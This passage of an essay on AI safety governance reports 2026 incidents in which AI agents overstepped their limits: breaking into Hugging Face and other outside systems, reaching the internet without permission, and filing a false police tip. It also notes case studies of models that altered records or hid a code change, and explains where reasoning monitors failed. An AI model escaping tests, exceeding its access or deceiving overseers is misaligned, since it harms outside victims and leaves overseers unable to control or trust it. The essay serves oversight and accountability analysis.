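| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
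| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days | 9 October |

Anthropic checked its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in the records since April. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have run that search, which supports the claim that insiders have the best data, but having the data didn't help until OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

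The quick search also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January break-in there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million (just under 2%) for closer reading by a Claude model, and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet, both without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders in charge of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Three days after the rebuild, agents broke into Hugging Face.

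This is structural secrecy, much like what Vaughan found at NASA. The repair also resembles how the shuttle's engineers fixed one local cause of erosion after another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI also had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, as saying that running models internally without safeguards was "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, though he did not say which.

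OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only what happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but leaves out late May and the first days of July, when people at OpenAI had their best chances to prevent it.

Outsiders were sometimes better than developers at noticing problems. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in one of its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used records from two public web services to trace agents' probing of government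 sites, including two failed hacking attempts. They found no case in which the agents obtained anything that wasn't already public. OpenAI confirmed two of the American cases and was still investigating a third, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

Australia's government did worse, which suggests that victims of a harm don't always notice it. It learned of the June intrusion from an email that OpenAI sent to a department's generic address. Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that an official inquiry will ask why the country's security agencies missed it.

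The false police tip was the least damaging of the five. A small Claude model was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the site's tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the testing only when it found the tip on 28 September, two months after it began reviewing transcripts. The company told the police nine days after finding the tip.

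Anthropic described this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Both can be right, because Anthropic was ranking incidents by the damage they did, while the police were objecting that a company had sent false evidence into a murder inquiry without knowing it. Sam Altman similarly defended OpenAI's slowness by saying that the company had dealt with the most severe incidents first.

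The delays in the table probably make detection look faster than it is. The table includes only incidents that somebody has found, so it omits any break-in from the spring that is still undiscovered, and the delay for such a break-in is already longer than most of those listed.

### What Anthropic made of its own incidents

In July Anthropic judged that three break-ins by its models were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, and their reasoning suggested that they believed it. Anthropic also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all of which favoured Anthropic.

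In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had replayed the most serious incident from various points, changing the evidence given to the model. Clearer evidence that the outside systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, unless the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. It regrets making strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

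The first verdict blamed a badly configured test, which suited Anthropic because a test is easier to fix than a badly behaved model. The company corrected the verdict in six weeks, which is quick compared with NASA's response to the O-ring problem. METR was about to examine the same transcripts, so Anthropic may have expected someone else to find the error. Still, it made the correction while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had good reason to leave the milder version alone.

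The correction also showed that the new monitors Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this incident because they also accepted the reasoning about a simulation.

Anthropic has also disclosed dangers that it found before they hurt anyone. In February 2026 it reported that, in some tests, two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). It rated the risk from models acting largely on their own as low but not negligible. It has since released case studies of models that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

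Disclosures like these make it risky to compare companies by counting their incidents. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of which companies searched for problems than of which have the most dangerous models. Similarly, if one parcel company films every junction and another films none, the first will report far more near misses, regardless of whose drivers are worse.

### Safety frameworks and rivals' moves

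Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether companies revise these frameworks in response to evidence of danger or to rivals' moves. They expect a company that is learning to make its thresholds stricter or more precise. If it is normalising risk, they expect its rules to become more permissive and the clauses that let it adjust to rivals to become more entrenched. They leave the test to future research.

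The rules on when to pause in Anthropic's framework have changed much as the normalisation account predicts. The framework's first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The company could loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

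Anthropic's main reason for replacing its old commitment was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It promised regular public reports on risk instead, and separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

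OpenAI had moved in the same direction. In April 2025 it revised its framework, first published in 2023, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 looks more like learning, because it added the dangers of models that manipulate people and models that resist being shut down. Researchers had reported such resistance in tests earlier that year.

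The companies tightened their working rules after the break-ins. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios reports that Anthropic moved staff onto security work and let each team return to its old job only after it had met set criteria.

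These changes were an appropriate response to safety information, but they were not enough. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The company had probably not got used to escapes, since it paused again, but it might not have needed to if it had fully understood the first one.

Developers tightened their day-to-day controls after accidents and, with rivals in mind, loosened their promises to stop. The tightening looks like learning. The loosening could be normalisation or a collective-action problem, and the test can't separate the two. In Polborn's model of a race, players who fully understand the danger still relax their restrictions to match the laxest player, so their rules would drift in the way Barkett and colleagues describe. Anthropic gave that sort of reason in February and did not argue that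 the danger had shrunk, whereas NASA's engineers had come to think that the damage to their seals was acceptable.

Timing is weak evidence too, because rivals release important models often. If major releases came at random about once a month, 63% of revisions made on arbitrary dates would come within a month after a release (1 − e⁻¹). A researcher would need to show that revisions follow rivals' releases more closely than chance would predict, or rely on the reasons companies give.

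Written promises do not always predict conduct either. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after it dropped its commitment to pause. The promise still had a value that a voluntary pause lacks. In the Chicago model, rivals slow down in response to a firm that can convincingly commit in advance, and they have less to rely on when a company decides case by case.

### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

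A company that sees the danger but can't stop alone should welcome a strong rule that also binds its rivals. Anthropic could describe the rule it wanted in the draft federal bill it privately circulated in the autumn of 2026. According to Wiblin, who strongly opposes the draft, halting the training of a dangerous model would require the commerce secretary to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and convince a judge, who would not defer to the regulator, that the risk was imminent and no milder measure would work.

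An order would last 45 days, and to renew it the government would have to prove the whole case again. Halting a model's training for a year would therefore take nine successful hearings, and a single loss would end the halt. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each one and the results were independent, it would win all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The real chance should be higher, because a judge who had agreed once would probably agree again.

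Wiblin is unsure whether the draft's phrase "present or impending" would cover even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year. The phrase would presumably be even less likely to cover the risk Hubinger estimates, more than 10% within a decade. Yet Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%.

The draft would also stop American states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. It would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. It also mentions the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A gap in the leaked text would leave them that power, but Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to remove it.

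Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that this was one of the things the company could have handled better, and attributed the trouble to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, the new version would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shut-off switches, but apparently would not let them halt training themselves.

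Wiblin's sympathetic explanation for the weak federal power is that some Trump administration officials are hostile to Anthropic and might use an easy stop order to extract political favours while ignoring real danger. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the draft took power away from the states. A company that distrusted the White House could have left state laws alone or, as Wiblin suggests, let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. A single national law would, however, appeal to a business that otherwise had to deal with fifty legislatures. Whatever the reason, the draft fits poorly with the view that Anthropic sees the danger and lacks only a rule that binds everyone, because it would have made that rule very hard to use against anyone, including a rival more reckless than Anthropic.

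OpenAI's position is less clear. Pachocki favours outside auditors, but Alex Bores accuses the company of fighting bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require them. Axios reported the accusation alongside OpenAI's statement that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said, "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue." His comment is candid, but it concerns reporting and does not answer the accusation about audits.

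Bores is a politician with a stake in such laws, and a company can support audits in principle while objecting to a badly written bill. Different people at OpenAI may also want different things. A chief scientist can sincerely argue for outside limits in an essay while the company's lobbyists still follow last year's instructions. If so, his essay is good evidence of what he sees, but not of what the company will accept. Employees have since helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers, which suggests its position was not settled.

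OpenAI announced its reporting framework in mid-September, about a week after it told Australia about the June intrusion. On 9 October, within hours of Anthropic disclosing its models' actions on official websites, the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify those affected by such incidents. The administration was responding to a harm to its own systems.

### Which harms developers leave to others

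Every incident in the table involves a model doing something nobody had asked for. AI can also do harm while working as its developer intended, for instance by putting people out of work. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that the industry has a reason to prefer talking about the distant future. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns on the social effects of automated systems.

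Loi and his co-authors argue that a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence. If people can control it, profits are safe, and if they can't, everyone may be dead and profits no longer matter. The company can also present itself as responsible while avoiding questions about energy and water use, discrimination, the conditions of the workers who help train AI, or chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. Loi and his co-authors take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a number of future lives so enormous that no present harm can outweigh the result. They add that this reasoning tends to favour dangers with short causal chains. A slower route to disaster, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat, gets less attention because it is harder to model.

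Events have weakened their claim that worrying requires no sacrifice. In 2026 two leading developers interrupted training because they feared losing control, at what OpenAI calls significant cost. But a present harm with identifiable victims finally prompted them to act, which supports AlgorithmWatch's case for concentrating on harms that somebody can be held to account for. The paper also treats very capable AI as more speculative than it looked a year later. Much of its evidence of influence concerns charitable foundations and political fellowships, so it shows little about why companies choose their topics. And developers sometimes raise harms even when doing so could hurt sales. In 2025, for example, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within a few years.

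A more mundane explanation for the selective attention is that companies find the harms their instruments can detect. A search of 481 million transcripts can find a break-in because the evidence is all in one place. It can't find a fall in wages or a strained water supply, because no single transcript contains anything wrong. Similarly, a parcel company's sensors record hard braking but not the closure of local shops because people order online. Better monitoring would worsen this imbalance, since developers would learn more about misbehaving models but nothing more about the effects of well-behaved ones.

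Mathematicians have described a harm of this second kind. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest honours, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The paper accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but it objects to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. A company that gets the proof first can announce a result, but no benchmark measures whether anyone understands the subject better afterwards.

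The medallists have a stake in this. They are the most successful people in a competition that has long rewarded solving famous problems, and AI companies are now beating them at it. They may have found it easier to see that solutions are only a proxy once somebody else was producing them. But they also know better than anyone at an AI company what a proof is for, and they are complaining about ordinary competitive conduct that no review of transcripts would have flagged.

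## Outside auditors, inspectors and accident investigators

Anthropic corrected its conclusion about its models' break-ins when METR was about to examine them. People tend to check their work more carefully when they expect someone else to check it.

A city worried about its parcel vans could make each company hire an auditor, send its own inspectors, or set up a team to investigate serious crashes. Auditors and inspectors mainly help with noticing and judging a harm, because they see figures that the company would otherwise keep to itself and have less reason to hope the figures show no harm. A crash investigator who deals with every company can more easily trace the harm to the schedules they all keep. But none of them can make a company slow down unless somebody with the power to punish it reads their reports.

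### Why companies get the audits they want

In most industries a firm chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace it the next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains how this distorts reports. Firms can shop around for a favourable result, so auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. Auditors can also charge less than their competitors by skipping the measurements, which hardly matter if the firm and the auditor have already agreed on the result.

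Outside auditing can go wrong even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a parcel company asks five honest auditors how many pedestrians same-day delivery injures each year. The true figure is 100, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 40. If the company hires whoever gives the lowest estimate, the official figure will average 53, the same error that an unusually unworried market leader makes. Choosing the auditor at random would bring the average back to 100.

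Who pays the fee also matters. Duflo and her co-authors cite research that compared the credit ratings two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year to measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, although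 a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 as they were. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

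Towards the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. Across all the pollutants, the results were:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a passing result under the old system was true about 66% of the time, not much better than the 56% that the regulator could have assumed without any audit. Under the new system, it was true about 92% of the time.

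The readings in the old reports also looked invented. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of readings as falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Somebody making up a figure would naturally pick one that passed without looking suspiciously good.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The overall reduction was concentrated at the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. As a result, the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison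 group account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

The managers of these plants may well have known their plants were over the limit. If so, the experiment helped the regulator see the harm, rather than the managers, and this made polluting riskier. The regulator was also willing to act, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. Honest audits might achieve much less where nobody punishes the violations they reveal.

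The researchers changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed. The auditors' readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the timing is weaker evidence than a separate random test would be. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups. The results persuaded the regulator to make random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The researchers' grant summary on Grantome reports that inspecting plants more often was less effective. It improved compliance modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

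### When a regulator gets too close

A government could avoid the problem of paid auditors by using its own inspectors, but they can end up serving the industry too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This regulatory capture may involve bribes, but more often a regulator hopes for a job in the industry or fears its allies in the legislature. A regulator with nothing to gain may still come to find the industry's assumptions reasonable, because he spends his days with people there whom he respects. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

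The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Airbus had announced a more efficient rival, and Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to Barkett and colleagues, this was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing originally meant it for rare situations but gradually gave it more power, and let it rely on a single sensor.

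Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis. They knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the arrangement had worked for decades. But in an internal survey from 2016 that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers during the certification.

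Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on two Boeing 737 MAX flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Delegating certification work to Boeing may explain why the agency missed the danger at first, but by then it had its own estimate of the risk.

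Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had far more direct contact with the banks they watched, and many had desks inside them. After the crash of 2008, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. In interviews for Beim's confidential 2009 report, some staff said that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had not pressed their concerns hard enough. Supervisors needed the banks' cooperation to get information, which made confrontation awkward. Staff also learned not to stray far from their own managers' views. One recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

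Beim relied on a small number of people looking back after a disaster, when it was natural to wish that somebody had been tougher, but the report is still a useful warning. The FAA was too far from the work and depended on Boeing to check it. The New York Fed had staff inside the banks, but they seem to have adopted much of the banks' view. Placing outsiders inside a company may help them notice more but make them worse at judging what they see.

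The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence that money matters more than outlook. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants that researchers had assigned to them. Their outlook can't have changed from one plant to the next, so the difference probably came from incentives. This also counts against the idea, which Duflo and colleagues mention, that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. But a Gujarat auditor spent only about three days a year at each plant. Changing how an inspector is paid might do little if he eats lunch with the same bankers for three years. Moving him to another bank more often, or having a stranger recheck some of his work, would be more likely to help.

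### Learning from accidents and near misses

America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents but has no power to make rules or fine anyone. It has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, the department's aviation regulator, as freely as it criticises an airline. It publishes its findings, and the department has to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute them.

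Accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are good at tracing a harm beyond the company that had the accident. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to a fault in MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, without simulating the many other alarms that a broken sensor would set off. It asked the FAA to look for the same mistaken assumptions about pilots' reactions in other aircraft as well as the 737 MAX. The board still depends on insiders, because the manufacturer understands the machine best and normally takes part in the investigation.

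Investigators usually arrive after people have died. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is meant to collect warnings earlier. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. No single airline had done anything very wrong with the information, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

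The reporting system began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong, and staff working for NASA remove the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't run it, since few pilots would confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, so it has clearly made it easier to speak up.

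It is much harder to say how many crashes either body has prevented. The NTSB calculates that recipients have adopted about 80% of its recommendations, but they may adopt the cheap ones first. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, radar, cockpit warnings and training have also improved, and no comparable country went without investigators. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean more danger or more honesty. The evidence is far weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, even though people usually recommend aviation as the example.

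Reports also have no effect if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that records from before the collision showed more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there. In 85 cases they had been within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

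Barkett and colleagues recommend AI versions of both bodies. If OpenAI had been able to report in confidence in late May that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have searched its own records weeks earlier. But Anthropic would have had to recognise that the warning applied to its own tests. An AI company also has more to fear than an airline from telling rivals what its systems can do.

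### Who chooses, who pays and who grants access in AI

In September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. They agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee receive the results. The accord is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

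The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to check the company against. The government also vets some models before release, but companies choose whether to take part. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to keep the details from the public.

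European regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

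*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It recommends that private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits. Many of its 45 or so authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and so could gain from more auditing, but they are fairly frank about the field's weaknesses, including auditors' dependence on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

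| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What secures access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system, for comparison | Chance | A central pool | The state's audit rules |
| White House Accord | The company | Left open | The company's consent |
| European Commission's evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | The law, backed by fines |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | The government | Presumably the government | The law, if Congress passes it |
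| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Left open, with rules against shopping around | Left open | Standard contracts |

Of these, the accord looks most like Gujarat's old system. Anthropic has already run into the difficulty. It chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first evaluator with access to its staff and training, and it pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with an AI company should do this work.

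Anthropic has also begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises that METR will publish its findings and says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. That would be a large improvement on testing a finished model from outside. But Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, and METR's staff will spend their days among people they may come to like, as the New York Fed's supervisors did.

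Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators. Two of the three people OpenAI fired in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

The EU does better on choice, payment and access, at least for the evaluations that the Commission carries out itself. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers also arrange outside evaluations of their own. Brundage and his co-authors note that signatories only have to do this if they can find a qualified evaluator, and that Meta had not signed when they wrote. Unlike a paid auditor, the Commission can use fines to make companies act. Its staff could still be captured, and it is too early to say how they will use their powers.

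Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, make people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and let an auditor assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits, but call for more research before recommending one. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same.

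Parts of the Gujarat experiment would be fairly easy to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a neutral body could randomly assign evaluators from a list of qualified ones. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests. This would be harder than measuring smoke twice, because two competent evaluators may disagree about what an AI model's behaviour means, but it would at least show whether the first team had run the tests.

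### Whether outsiders know enough to judge

Many people in the industry doubt that an outsider can judge a frontier model. Barkett and colleagues, who favour outside evaluation, concede that the laboratories' lead in expertise grows every year. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised non-profits and government institutes worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts.

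They also divide audits into four levels of assurance. Evaluators now reach only the first, which relies heavily on what the company tells them. The second uses much more private information and examines the whole company as well as its models. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. An accord that requires an auditor without naming a level leaves unclear how thorough the audit must be.

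An auditor can notice that a company has broken its own rules without knowing how to build a model. Someone with a checklist and the right to inspect could have found that OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring software for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between verifying a company's claims and evaluating how safe its systems are. Verification depends more on access than on exceptional skill, so governments and auditors could start with it while they train more people. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also done some harder work, finding safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

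Auditors' lack of skill is a better argument for training them and giving them access than for leaving companies to check themselves. It is a serious problem when auditors must judge whether a new and strange behaviour is dangerous. An AI evaluator may have to rely on the company's explanation of its own model, as NASA's reviewers relied on the booster engineers' analysis, and the evaluator's signed report could then make the model look safer than anyone had shown it to be.

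Most audits are limited in scope, and more skilled auditors would not change that. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on harms they can link directly to what one company does or fails to do, such as break-ins, stolen models or users who become dependent on a chatbot. They leave aside changes to the economy and the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, though they don't oppose auditing for those. An auditor with several clients could notice that all of them had shortened their safety tests after a rival's release, but reporting this would be outside the auditor's job if each contract covered only one company's compliance with its own policies.

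## Protected dissent, and a say for those who bear the harm

Outside auditors help most when nobody inside a company has looked for harm. Thiokol's engineers had looked before Challenger's last launch, and their managers overruled them. A company could give people like those engineers more power or more protection. A government could also consult people who have no success to protect, including those the competition hurts.

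### Engineers who do not answer to the schedule

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 thought NASA had let the wrong people decide what was safe. One member, Stephen Turcotte, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to Graham Warwick of the aviation site FlightGlobal. The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers from them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under such a rule, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times in a row.

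The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA soon set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which ran independent tests and reviews but could only advise. NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Within a few years, the agency moved it into the engineering departments of its field centres. This kept it outside the programmes' budgets but put it closer to their daily work than the board had proposed.

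A launch review in June 2006 tested the new arrangement. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to recommend launching Discovery, because foam could still come loose from part of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They recorded their objection but did not appeal, because the crew could wait for rescue on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July, which proves little about who was right. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin heard the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it.

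### Appointed dissenters and imagined failures

If nobody objects to a plan, a manager can appoint someone to argue against it. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that this works as well as sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained an appointed one. They tested three versions of the appointed role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. In a related experiment, an appointed advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Perhaps people feel they have considered the opposing view once someone has been assigned to argue it.

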